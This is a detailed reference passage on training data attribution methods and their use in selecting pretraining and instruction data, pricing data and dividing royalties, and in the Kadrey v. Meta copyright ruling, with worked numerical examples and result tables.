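Both large studies in this section rely on TrackStar, but attribution methods rank differently from one test to another. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar performed far better than TRAK at searching millions of encyclopedia sentences. In Yu and colleagues' test, which had one document per invented fact and no distractors, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and TrackStar's was below 0.35. The implementations, models and tasks all differed, so neither result establishes which method is better for mapping a corpus.

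Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured agreement between attribution methods directly. For each test item, they ranked the training documents by every method and correlated the rankings. They applied 12 methods to seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Four methods used gradients, including the plain dot product behind TracIn and a version of the influence function. The others compared the model's internal activations, the output of separate text-embedding models, or the words in the documents. The study did not include TrackStar.

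Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied by task, but it was stable across models. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. They suggest that agreement on these pairwise comparisons explains why different methods often do equally well in practical tests, even when their full rankings disagree.

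Different attribution methods might produce more similar maps of segments than rankings of documents, because averaging over a segment partly cancels random errors. Averaging doesn't cancel systematic biases, such as that of dot products towards long documents. In the OLMo sample, industrial documentation averages over 5,700 words and the book-club pages 245, so switching from cosines to dot products could change the map considerably. A method based on shared words would probably favour segments whose vocabulary resembles the benchmark's.

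One could check this fairly simply by scoring the same 5.68 million documents with a second method, such as EK-FAC or the log-odds version of the gradient dot product, and correlating the two sets of 576 segment means. Low agreement would mean that the map depends on the choice of method as well as on the data. Even if agreement were high, both methods could still share an error that only retraining or a well-controlled unlearning test can reveal.

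## Choosing training data by attribution scores

If influence scores estimate how data affects a model, developers should be able to train better models by using the scores to choose data. Researchers test this by training a model on the highest-scoring data and comparing it with models trained on data chosen at random or with a simpler filter. The test takes only a few training runs, so researchers have applied it to models too large to retrain hundreds of times.

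### What a good selection proves

A method can select training data well even if its scores are inaccurate, because the selection depends only on which corpora score above the cut-off. Suppose four corpora would change a benchmark score by +4, +3, −5 and −6 points, the effects are additive, and a method gives the corpora scores of 1, 9, −1 and −2. A developer who trains on the two highest-scoring corpora gains 7 points, as much as with perfect scores, while a random pair loses 2 points on average. Yet the method ranks the best two corpora in the wrong order and scores one nine times as high as the other, when their true effects are 3 and 4 points. With web text, part of any gain could come from avoiding spam and garbled pages, which a method can do without accurately estimating how each good page affected the model.

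Choosing corpora by their individual scores can also produce a poor combination, even when the scores are accurate. In the earlier example of three overlapping corpora, A and B have the highest individual scores but reach only 7 together, whereas A and C would reach 9.

Data that built a capability may also add little later in training. In the one-parameter model from the section on TracIn, three steps on the same document lower the query loss by 0.375, then 0.094, then 0.023. Matlin and colleagues also cite studies with limited data in which models trained on unfiltered text overtook models trained on filtered text, once the filtered-text models had repeated their smaller pool too often. The best selection for a short run may therefore be a poor choice for a long one.

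### DsDm and pretraining text

An early large test of selection by attribution came from Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*. They used TRAK to choose pretraining text from the web corpus C4:

1. Cut the corpus into 217 million chunks of 1,024 tokens, and calculate every chunk's gradient on four proxy models with 125 million parameters each.
2. For each example of a target task, estimate how much including each chunk would change the loss.
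3. Average these estimates over the examples.
4. Keep the chunks with the lowest averages, which are the ones that should reduce the loss most.

Because the estimates simply add up, the last step is a matter of sorting, but the method ignores redundancy.

In the first experiment, Engstrom and colleagues selected data separately for each of four tasks and trained 125-million-parameter models on it. On all four tasks, these models did at least as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected text with ten times the computation. Two filters that choose text resembling the target task did not beat random selection on two of the tasks. The gain shrank as Engstrom and colleagues selected more of the corpus, as expected if the ranking is sound.

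The selected text often looked unhelpful. For SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages, it included an advertisement with a question about what kind of sofa the reader wants. For two other tasks, much of it looked like nonsense. Some of the lowest-ranked chunks for SQuAD contained questions and answers, yet training on the lowest-ranked text gave worse results than training on random text. As in the removal tests with TRAK, a text's resemblance to the task was a poor predictor of its usefulness for training.

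In the second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues wanted a model that was good at many tasks. They selected data for three targets together (SQuAD, trivia questions from *Jeopardy!*, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage) and tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on 15 other benchmarks. The table below shows the published accuracies averaged by category. The last column is for a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with twice the computation.

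| Category | Random, 1.3B | DsDm, 1.3B | Random, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

Engstrom and colleagues describe the result as doubling the value of computation, because DsDm matched the larger model's average. But the method improved certain capabilities more than it improved the model in general. Nearly all of the gain is in reading comprehension and world knowledge, which resemble two of the three targets. On commonsense reasoning and language understanding, DsDm was slightly worse than random selection, and the larger model was clearly better.

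None of the competing selection methods clearly beat random selection. Giving the two similarity filters DsDm's three target tasks didn't help them, so DsDm's advantage came from how it scored the text as well as from the choice of targets.

Selecting the data took more computation than training the final model. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training the four proxies took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and calculating gradients for the whole corpus took about 6.7 × 10²⁰ more. Training the final 1.3-billion-parameter model took 2 × 10²⁰, and matching its result with random data took twice as much. If random data still needed twice the computation at larger sizes, the savings from a single run would begin to cover the computation spent on selection at around 2.8 billion parameters. Engstrom and colleagues make a similar argument,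 pointing out that gradients on a 125-million-parameter model take 24 to 1,400 times less computation than on models with 3 to 175 billion parameters, and that developers can store the gradients and reuse them for other targets.

### LESS and instruction data

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to instruction tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from examples of requests and good responses. The score is

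LESS(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ × cos[∇L(q; wᵢ), Γ(z; wᵢ)], summed over checkpoints i

where Γ is the update that Adam would make after training on document z, including its momentum and its rescaling of each parameter. TracIn would have the plain gradient in its place.

The formula uses a cosine because a dot product would strongly favour short responses. Xia and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of a response, and the token gradients partly cancel in that average, so longer responses have smaller gradients. Selecting by the dot product gave markedly worse models.

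The method uses checkpoints and Adam's running averages, but both depend on the training data, which the developer has yet to choose. Xia and colleagues therefore first train for four passes on a random 5% of the examples. They use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, and then compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. If a benchmark has several parts, each example's score is its highest score on any part, because averaging the query gradients would lose information when opposing ones cancel.

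"LESS: Selecting Influential Data for Targeted Instruction Tuning" chose 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks: MMLU, TyDi QA (questions about passages in nine languages) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Benchmark | Random 5% | Keyword search (BM25), 5% | LESS, 5% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
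| TyDi QA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

In five of nine comparisons across three models and three benchmarks, training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected using the target model's own gradients beat training on the full dataset. For a question in Bengali, keyword search returned Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS returned an English example that required finding an answer in a passage. This suggests that gradients can reflect both what a task requires and the words it uses.

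Better estimates also seemed to give better selections. LESS averaged 49.3 over the three benchmarks with the standard preliminary training and 50.5 when that training used all the data. It averaged 46.2 with gradients from the base model before any preliminary training, about the same as random selection at 46.0, although that version also lacked the Adam correction. Xia and colleagues note that LESS gives two copies of an example the same score, and that a lower loss does not always mean better answers after instruction tuning.

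Calculating the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. Selecting data for a new benchmark then took less than a minute, so the method takes less compute per benchmark when a developer has many of them.

### Group-MATES

DsDm and LESS, both from early 2024, score each document separately. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Group-MATES, which is meant to select documents that work well together. It extends MATES, a 2024 method that measures the effects of some documents individually and trains a small language model to predict the effects of the rest.

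Neither method relies on TRAK or TracIn scores. Group-MATES takes a checkpoint of the model, trains it on one document and then on another, and measures how far the loss falls on 128 examples of instructions. The researchers did this for 80,000 pairs. They then trained an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers, to predict the results:

effect of the pair = I₁ + [1 + α × (1 − s / β) − 1] × I₂ = I₁ + α × (1 − s / β) × I₂

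Here I₁ and I₂ are the predicted effects of the two documents, s is the similarity of their embeddings (from −1 to 1), and α and β are learned numbers that both start at 1. At those starting values, if I₁ is 3 and I₂ is 2, the prediction is 5 for unrelated documents (s = 0), 3.4 for similar ones (s = 0.8) and 6 for complementary ones (s = −0.5). One complementary pair was a solution to an equation using the greatest common divisor and a page defining that term.

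Group-MATES builds a training set one document at a time, accounting for how each candidate interacts with those already chosen. Comparing every pair in a large corpus would take too long, so the method first divides the corpus into 10,000 clusters and considers interactions only within each cluster.

Yu, Peng and colleagues tested the method on DataComp-LM (DCLM), a public data-selection competition whose text has already been heavily filtered. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, then multiplied by 100.

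| Selection method | 412M parameters | 1.4B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| Classifier of educational value | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| MATES (individual effects) | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

Group-MATES improved the score over random selection by 10.1% on the smaller model and 4.2% on the larger. Its advantage over MATES shrank from 5.6% to 1.3%, a difference of 0.4 points that could be random variation between runs. The paper's headline claim of a 5% gain over individual scores therefore applies only to the smaller model.

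In an ablation on the smaller model, removing the interaction term lowered the score from 23.5 to 22.7, a loss of about a third of the gain over random selection. Interactions may offer further gains. In a short experiment covering the last 100 training steps, Yu, Peng and colleagues almost doubled the improvement by selecting documents with directly measured group effects instead of the predictor. The predictor was good at finding pairs that overlap but poor at finding pairs that strongly reinforce each other.

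Selection took 12.2% of the total computation for the smaller model and 6.7% for the larger. These shares are modest partly because each measurement needs only two training steps.

### DATE-LM's comparison with simpler methods

Researchers who introduce a selection method usually choose its settings and the methods it is compared with themselves. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with three tasks: selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to the documents the model learned them from. Its baselines include keyword search, similarity between a model's internal representations, and classifiers built for a specific purpose.

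For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter model after 10,000 or 30,000 steps and trained it for 200 more steps on text that each method selected. The table shows each method's average accuracy on seven benchmarks and its estimated computation relative to random selection.

| Selection method | Computation | From 10,000 steps | From 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1× | 46.73 | 49.83 |
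| Keyword search (BM25) | 1× | 47.49 | 50.26 |
| Classifier of educational value | 1.07× | 47.73 | 50.63 |
| MATES | 1.13× | 47.76 | 50.13 |
| Representation similarity | 4.3× | 47.54 | 50.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 11× | 47.56 | 50.26 |

The gradient cosine beat keyword search by only 0.07 points at 10,000 steps and did no better than it at 30,000. MATES narrowly led at 10,000 steps but fell to last among the selection methods at 30,000. All of the gains over random selection are somewhat inflated, because Jiao and colleagues added random noise to every method's scores to make the selections more varied, tried several amounts of noise, and reported the best result. With the wrong amount, attribution methods could do worse than random selection.

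Examples for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B were selected with a different target each time. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and RDS+ is a weighted form of representation similarity.

| Selection method | Computation | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three) | 1× | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 1× | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| RDS+ | 6× | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
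| Gradient cosine | 11× | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 11× | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

LESS fell below the random average on all three benchmarks, though by no more than 0.2 points on two of them. The original results could still be right, because this comparison used a different model and pool of examples. However, the result fits Heo and colleagues' later finding that the examples with the highest individual influence made a worse training set than random ones. The baseline's design also matters, because a simpler version of representation similarity did worse than random selection in Xia and colleagues' tests, while RDS+ was the best method on two benchmarks in this comparison.

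The attribution methods often mistook safe refusals for toxic examples when the two had similar wording. They scored at most 0.52 out of 1 on a measure of detection accuracy, compared with 0.82 for WildGuard, a purpose-built classifier. They did better at tracing facts after Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents so that shared names no longer identified them. For a one-billion-parameter model, LESS put 50% of the supporting documents among its top 50 results, compared with 31% for keyword search. For an eight-billion-parameter model, though, the best gradient method and representation similarity tied at 63%.

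Jiao and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting and that simple baselines can be competitive. Gradient-based methods are easiest to justify when a developer needs to know which training data taught the model something, and hardest to justify when a classifier can recognise the wanted text directly.

### Fitting a regression to different mixtures

A developer who only wants to know how much of each corpus to use doesn't need influence scores. In RegMix (Liu et al., 2025), the developer trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts the loss from each corpus's share, and trains the large model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. This resembles a datamodel fitted to corpora. Because the shares vary widely between runs, it avoids the main weakness of tests on random subsets of documents, in which the shares barely change.

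Suppose three small models trained on 10%, 30% and 50% code have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.5. A straight line fitted to these points slopes down, so minimizing loss along it would mean training only on code. A parabola through all three points has its minimum at 33%. The regression can therefore capture diminishing returns, which a single influence score misses because it measures only the slope at the present mixture.

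The number of training runs limits how finely a developer can divide the data. For k segments, a regression with a term for each segment and each pair has k × (k + 1) / 2 coefficients, and fitting it without further assumptions takes at least that many runs. WebOrganizer's 24 topics would need at least 300 runs, but its 576 combinations of topic and format would need at least 166,176. Methods such as TRAK and TracIn can score millions of documents using a few models, and the developer can regroup the scores afterwards.

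Regression can take much less compute than gradient attribution when there are few segments. The table compares the approaches. The figures for DsDm and for a hypothetical regression study are estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The hypothetical study trains 300 models of 10 million parameters on a billion tokens each. The Group-MATES figure is the published one for its larger model.

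| Method | Operations spent on selection | Unit it can choose between |
|---|---|---|
| DsDm | about 9 × 10²⁰ | Chunks of 1,024 tokens |
| Group-MATES | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | Documents |
| Regression on 24 segments | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Segments |

The regression takes little computation because its models are tiny, but the best mixture for them may not be the best for a large model. Matlin and colleagues cite evidence that data rankings from proxy models can differ from what helps larger ones. A fixed mixture also cannot adapt when the most useful data changes during training. More recent methods adjust the mixture as training proceeds. Adaptive Data Optimization (2025) bases the adjustments on scaling laws that predict how the loss on each domain will fall with more data, while TiKMiX (2026) uses influence estimates. According to Matlin and colleagues, reported results for methods like these include improvements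 at equal computation in the settings tested, but also some worse results.

### When a document is too large a unit

Dividing the data more finely can justify the extra computation. In the earlier example of a small language model's toxic output, Coalson and colleagues (2025) cut toxicity by at most 10% when they deleted the 10% of documents with the highest EK-FAC scores. IF-Guide, which penalises small clusters of tokens instead, cut it by a factor of 4 to 10. Deleting documents also harmed the model more. Dropping half of them raised perplexity by 21% and worsened results on LAMBADA by 13%.

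Matlin and colleagues explain that the document scores mixed common function words shared with the toxic queries, isolated outlier tokens in harmless text, and passages that were actually toxic. Averaging the token scores makes this worse. If a page of 1,000 tokens has 20 toxic ones that score 5 each and the rest score zero, its average is 0.1. A harmless page whose tokens all score 0.12 because of common shared words ranks higher, so a developer would delete it first.

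Coalson and colleagues dealt with the shared words by subtracting the gradients of non-toxic queries. To exclude isolated outliers, they looked for dense clusters of very high-scoring tokens. These clusters made up about 2% of all tokens. Penalising them worked in models of up to a billion parameters, without an unacceptable loss of fluency. Tokens chosen with the smallest model also worked for larger ones, but only on the same text. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has shown whether the method works on a new corpus, or whether it beats a simple classifier of toxic tokens once you count the computation for EK-FAC.

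### Attribution at equal total cost

Matlin and colleagues propose making that comparison the general standard. They argue that a ranking of documents is mainly useful for the run that produced it, whereas a property that explains the ranking could help select new data for many runs. For example, attribution might show that worked explanations help with a certain kind of reasoning. A developer could then train a classifier to find such text in any corpus without computing more gradients.

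One suggested test of such a property is to calculate attribution on a corpus of 10 billion tokens, turn the result into a classifier or token filter, and use it to select 10 billion tokens from a separate corpus of 20 billion. The test would compare a one-billion-parameter model trained on this selection with models trained on data chosen by perplexity, quality classifiers, embedding similarity and adjusted mixtures. Every method would have the same limit on total computation. If attribution takes 30 units and another filter takes 2, the other filter leaves 28 more units for training on more tokens or trying more mixtures.

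The attribution-based filter would have to beat the best competitor by a statistically significant margin on tasks not used in the attribution, with at least three training runs per method. It would also have to do so without harming other abilities, for instance by losing no more than half a percentage point of accuracy on them. If it failed for two different target capabilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

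Existing results are mixed. DsDm would probably fail in a single run of the size tested, since random selection matched it with far less total computation. Group-MATES would have a better chance because, for the larger model, random selection would get only about 7% more computation, whereas raising average accuracy by 2 points in Engstrom and colleagues' tests took twice as much. However, neither study tested a reusable property, and Matlin and colleagues report no experiment of their own.

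The standard is strict because it counts all the compute used for attribution against one later run, although a property that proved useful in ten runs could spread that compute over all of them. A failure could mean either that the property doesn't matter or that the influence scores that suggested it are wrong. Matlin and colleagues recommend retraining small models to find out which before discarding the property.

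## Using attribution to price data and divide payments

A corpus score can be used to set a payment only if it measures what the payment is for, and buyers, sellers and courts need different measurements. A developer considering buying a corpus wants to know how much it would add to the data the developer already has. A seller who has agreed to take a share of the revenue wants a rule, such as the Shapley value, that divides the whole sum among the contributors. A court assessing what a developer gained from using work without permission has to compare the model with one trained without that work.

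These questions have very different answers for the three overlapping corpora from the start of this reference. Suppose each benchmark point brings the developer $1 million.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would A add for a developer that has only C? | $6 million |
| What would A add for a developer that has B and C? | $1 million |
| What is A's Shapley share when the model uses all three? | $3.5 million |
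| What would the developer lose without A? | $1 million |
| What would the developer lose without A and B? | $7 million |

Corpus A has no single price, because its value to a buyer depends on what the buyer already owns. The last two rows also show why the owners of A and B might prefer to negotiate together, since a joint threat to withdraw is worth seven times as much as a threat from either alone.

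### Proposals for sharing revenue

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes that copyright owners let developers train on their work in exchange for a share of the revenue. The method calculates a Shapley value for each owner to set that share. If the developer in the example paid out all $10 million, A's and B's owners would each receive $3.5 million and C's owner would receive $3 million.

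Each owner's share depends on the query. One test in the paper uses simple mathematics questions, and the same owners might receive quite different shares for poetry. Exact Shapley values would require 1,024 models for ten owners, so a market with thousands of sellers would have to rely on estimates.

For music, *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a royalty system called Generative Content ID, modelled on YouTube's system for identifying copyrighted material. It would trace the value of a generated piece back to the recordings that influenced the model, using data attribution methods instead of retraining. The paper concludes that paying the owners of recordings that the new piece resembles, though simpler, would be a poor way to set royalties. It found that similarity can identify the most influential recordings but misses the broader contribution of the training data. For example,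 the model may have learned something about harmony from a song that doesn't sound like the piece it generates.

Sundararajan and Krichene (2022), in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, used TracIn to measure what people give to a model and what they get back. They studied systems whose users also supply the training data, such as music recommenders and models that predict disease. A person's outflow is the total influence of their data on predictions for everyone else, and their inflow is the total influence of everyone else's data on predictions for them. Someone with an outflow of 8 and an inflow of 6 has an inflow-to-outflow ratio of 0.75, which means they get back three quarters of what they give.

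Sundararajan and Krichene avoided scoring every pair of training example and prediction by adding up gradients before taking dot products. The shortcut of averaging query gradients uses the same idea.

Each person's expected inflow provably equals their expected outflow if the training examples and the later predictions come from the same distribution and the training batches are independent. The proof relies on the dot product of two gradients being the same whichever one belongs to the training example. In experiments on one recommender dataset and two health datasets, inflow and outflow were fairly well balanced on average.

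Where this balance holds, there is less reason to pay users for their data, but it is unlikely to hold for the owner of a large corpus. A newspaper may supply a million articles and ask the model very few questions, which breaks the assumption behind the proof. Sundararajan and Krichene give a similar case of people who join a system late and benefit from it without contributing. Their ledger also leaves out the value of creating the content, which is what authors and musicians want to be paid for.

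Existing music licences are much simpler than any of these proposals. Where licences for AI training exist, they set a flat fee for a catalogue or genre, according to *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A flat fee requires neither gradients nor a measure of similarity, but it doesn't grow with the revenue from the model's output.

### Selling the same corpus twice

Shapley payments reward a seller for entering the same data more than once. Suppose A's owner lists an exact copy of A under another name. The copy adds no new information, so the total stays at 10 points, but the owner's payment rises from 3.5 to 4.33 and B's falls from 3.5 to 2.67.

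This happens because B adds 6 points if it arrives before every version of A, and 1 point otherwise. With one version of A, B comes first in half of the possible orders. With two versions, B comes first in only a third of them, so its average falls to (6 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2.67. The two versions of A share the rest of the 7 points that A and B jointly add. C's payment stays the same.

| Listings of A | Paid to A's owner | Paid to B's owner | Paid to C's owner |
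|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

With more and more listings, A's payment approaches 6 and B's approaches 1, as if A had always arrived first.

Paying each seller the leave-one-out effect removes this incentive, because once a copy is in the training set, removing either version changes nothing and both earn zero. A's owner would lose money by copying A, but a rival could also reduce A's payment to zero by listing a copy.

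A marketplace could delete exact duplicates before calculating payments, or treat all listings of the same content as one player. Either method would restore the original payments in this example, but the marketplace would still have to decide who owns content that two sellers claim. Paraphrased copies are harder to catch. The marketplace could reduce payments for similar data, but A and B also overlap heavily, and their owners may have worked independently. A penalty strong enough to stop disguised copying would also take money from honest sellers. Treating each owner as one player, however many datasets they list, is fairer to honest sellers but fails if one person can sell through several companies.

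Dividing revenue in proportion to TracIn scores is unfair in a different way. In the earlier example of two identical documents, the owner of the document used first in training would get 80% of the money. Averaging scores over several training runs, each with the data in a random order, would even out the payments, but the developer would have to pay for the extra runs.

### When a score is precise enough for royalties

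Zhang and colleagues ask how accurate attribution has to be before royalties make more sense than a flat fee. In their model, a platform pays each music catalogue

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × influence score × revenue

The royalty makes the payment follow the catalogue's contribution, but a noisy score also makes the payment unpredictable, and many musicians prefer a steady income. Zhang and colleagues balance the two with this rule:

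royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1

Risk aversion measures how much the owner dislikes variable payments. Informativeness is the slope of a regression that predicts the true effect from the influence score. If the score equals the true effect plus random noise, informativeness is S / (1 + S), where S is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the noise. For an owner with a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate is 25% when S is 1 and 2.4% when S is 0.05.

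The rule assumes that the platform, or a regulator, wants payments to track contributions. Zhang and colleagues show that a platform that cares only about its profit from a given catalogue would choose a fixed fee no matter how precise the score is, because it would have to compensate the owner for the risk of royalties. Better attribution would make royalties more workable, but companies might still not offer them.

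Zhang and colleagues tested how precise current methods are by fine-tuning two music models and retraining each with one artist's catalogue left out at a time. They took the change in the model's loss on generated music as the catalogue's true effect, and compared it with scores from EK-FAC, TRAK, a TRAK variant called D-TRAK, and LoGra, an influence function method.

| | Audio model | Model of written melodies and harmonies |
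|---|---|---|
| Catalogues | 22 | 100 |
| Attribution methods | EK-FAC, D-TRAK | LoGra, TRAK |
| Catalogues precise enough for royalties | at most 1 | 0 |
| Difference in the scale of the two methods' scores | about 1,000 times | about 10¹³ times |

The one possible exception was a classical catalogue of 31 tracks, and only when D-TRAK was used and the owner's risk aversion was 1 or less. EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the true effects rose for 6 of the 22 audio catalogues, and D-TRAK's did for 3. Zhang and colleagues estimate that closing half of the gap between current and perfect attribution would take a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

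This directly tests what a payment scheme needs, because it removes whole catalogues and checks the size of the scores as well as their order. It probably understates the methods' accuracy somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues trained one model without each catalogue, so some of the apparent error may be random variation between runs. The results also come from fine-tuning and may not carry over to pretraining.

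Large differences in the scale of the scores matter less if the platform divides a fixed sum in proportion to them. Owners with scores of 2, 1 and 1 receive 50%, 25% and 25%, and they would receive the same if every score were 1,000 times larger. Dividing a fixed sum does not correct scores with the wrong sign, or a method that overstates one catalogue's effect more than another's.

### One book and millions of books

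The value of training data became an issue in court when thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Meta had downloaded the books from online libraries that distribute them without permission. Meta argued fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

In a reply brief, Meta (2025) cited an expert witness to argue that any single book contributes negligibly to a model's performance. It added that licensing would take hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations, and concluded that a market for books as training data was unlikely to form. *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025) quotes an expert witness for the company as saying that one book changes performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise".

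A result indistinguishable from noise gives only an upper limit on a book's effect. If each of 7 million books really improved a model by 0.06%, the gains would add up to 420,000%. The true average effect must be far smaller, and no practical experiment could detect it. Suppose 100,000 books together raise a benchmark score by 5 points, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point. The average book contributes 0.00005 points. Estimating that effect with a standard error half its size would take about 800 million training runs with the book and as many without it. A few runs with all 100,000 books and a few without them would clearly show the combined 5-point effect.

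Overlap widens the gap between the value of one book and the value of all of them. Suppose the first 10,000 books give half of the possible 5-point gain, the next 10,000 give half of what is left, and so on. After 100,000 books, removing any 10,000 of them lowers the score by only about 0.005 points. The losses for all ten groups add up to about 0.05 points, but removing every book would lower the score by about 5.

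Documents from the case suggest that Meta tested books in bulk. dev.ua's *Court documents reveal Meta's secret experiments in AI training* reports that Meta's researchers replaced some of Llama's training data with books from LibGen, one of the unauthorised libraries. According to press reports, this improved results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5% with science, technology and fiction books together and by 6% with fiction alone. These gains depend on which data the books replaced, and a few benchmark results do not establish a general value for books. But they are much more relevant to a bulk buyer than the effect of one book.

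The choice of benchmark can also make a single book's effect easier to see. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* discusses a study in which Jia and Nagaraj removed a character's name from short passages in 12,916 books and asked language models to supply it. They estimated that a book's presence in Books3, a collection of pirated books, raised accuracy on that book by 21 to 23% for GPT models and 7 to 9% for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model, but they found no effect for a small Llama model. The effects were larger for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries elsewhere in the training data. This is consistent with the idea that overlap with other training data reduces a book's effect. However, the test measures knowledge of a particular book, and a book that teaches a model its characters' names may not measurably improve general reading comprehension.

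### The ruling in Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on the training claim in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, but not on the grounds that a single book has little value. The court described books as especially valuable training data because they are long, consistent and well written, and noted that Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. It also found it hard to believe that no licensing market would develop. It reasoned that if one book is worth too little to justify a negotiation, developers would presumably want to license large numbers at once.

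The court nevertheless refused to count lost licence fees as harm. It found that training a language model was a "transformative" use, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. If losing a fee for such a use counted as harm, copyright owners could win every fair use case by pointing to the fee they would have charged. Under this reasoning, even a perfect estimate of what the books added to Llama would not have won the case for the authors.

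The court found more promise in the argument that Llama could flood the market with competing books. It said this harm should be assessed by comparing the present market with one in which developers had not trained their models on copyrighted books. This is a leave-group-out question in which the group is copyrighted books as a whole and the capability is writing books that compete with the authors' own. The authors presented no meaningful evidence on this question, so the court ruled for Meta, but it stressed that the decision applied only to those thirteen authors.

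Training one model with copyrighted books and one without would supply part of the missing evidence. The court assumed that a model trained only on public-domain books would be considerably worse, and cited evidence that books improve creativity and long-form writing, but it had no such comparison for competing books. That assumption needs testing because, in the Norwegian experiments, the benefit of the restricted text nearly disappeared in models that started from Mistral. Even if the two models clearly differed, the authors would still have to show that readers bought the generated books instead of theirs. Judges also disagree about whether such harm counts. Two days earlier, in a case against Anthropic, another judge of the same court had dismissed it as no different from the competition created by teaching schoolchildren to write well.

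### Who calculates the scores

Authors normally cannot access the model's parameters, checkpoints or the rest of the training data, so they cannot check the developer's influence scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that this uncertainty affects behaviour as well as trust. Musicians who overestimate how well the platform can trace their work put in too much effort, and those who underestimate it may leave. Changing the contract does not solve the problem, but publishing the measured precision of the platform's tracing would help.

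Owners could also manipulate scores if they were allowed to report their own. Zhang and colleagues analyse an owner who moves every score part of the way towards the average. If the owner halves each score's distance from the average, the expected payment stays the same but its variance falls by three quarters. This benefits an owner who dislikes risk, and no contract combining a fee with a proportional royalty can remove the incentive. Zhang and colleagues propose that the platform calculate the scores, with oversight by an outside auditor, a collecting society (which gathers royalties for its members) or a regulator.

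The auditor matters because the platform has a financial interest in the scores. When EK-FAC and D-TRAK disagree about whether a catalogue helped, the platform could choose the method that costs it less, or a benchmark that suits it. Basing scores on a random sample of real customer requests would make it harder for the platform to choose a convenient benchmark and for sellers to tailor their data to a known test. The auditor would need access to those requests as well as to the model.

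Competition between platforms may do little to improve attribution scores. In Zhang and colleagues' model of platforms bidding for exclusive rights to a catalogue, only the platform with the most precise attribution profits from its precision, so a platform that is behind earns nothing from improving until it overtakes the leader, even though better attribution would benefit the market as a whole.

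Paying broad groups based on audited retraining avoids many of these difficulties. An auditor could divide the data into ten groups, such as newspapers, fiction and computer code, and train small proxy models with each group left out in turn. With eight runs per condition, this would take 88 runs, compared with 8,192 for exact Shapley values. The auditor would not need influence scores, and a seller who listed the same book twice would not change the group's total.

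The groups should reflect how owners can negotiate. If A and B are separate groups, the removal effects add up to only 5 of the 10 points, and someone has to decide who gets the rest. If A and B form one group, the effects are 7 and 3, which add up to all 10. Each group also needs a rule for dividing its payment, such as an equal sum for each book or a rate per word. These rules are easy to apply and check, but they pay a distinctive work no more than an ordinary one of the same length. Zhang and colleagues warn that when every creator gets the same terms, those with the best alternatives leave first, and their work is often the hardest to replace.
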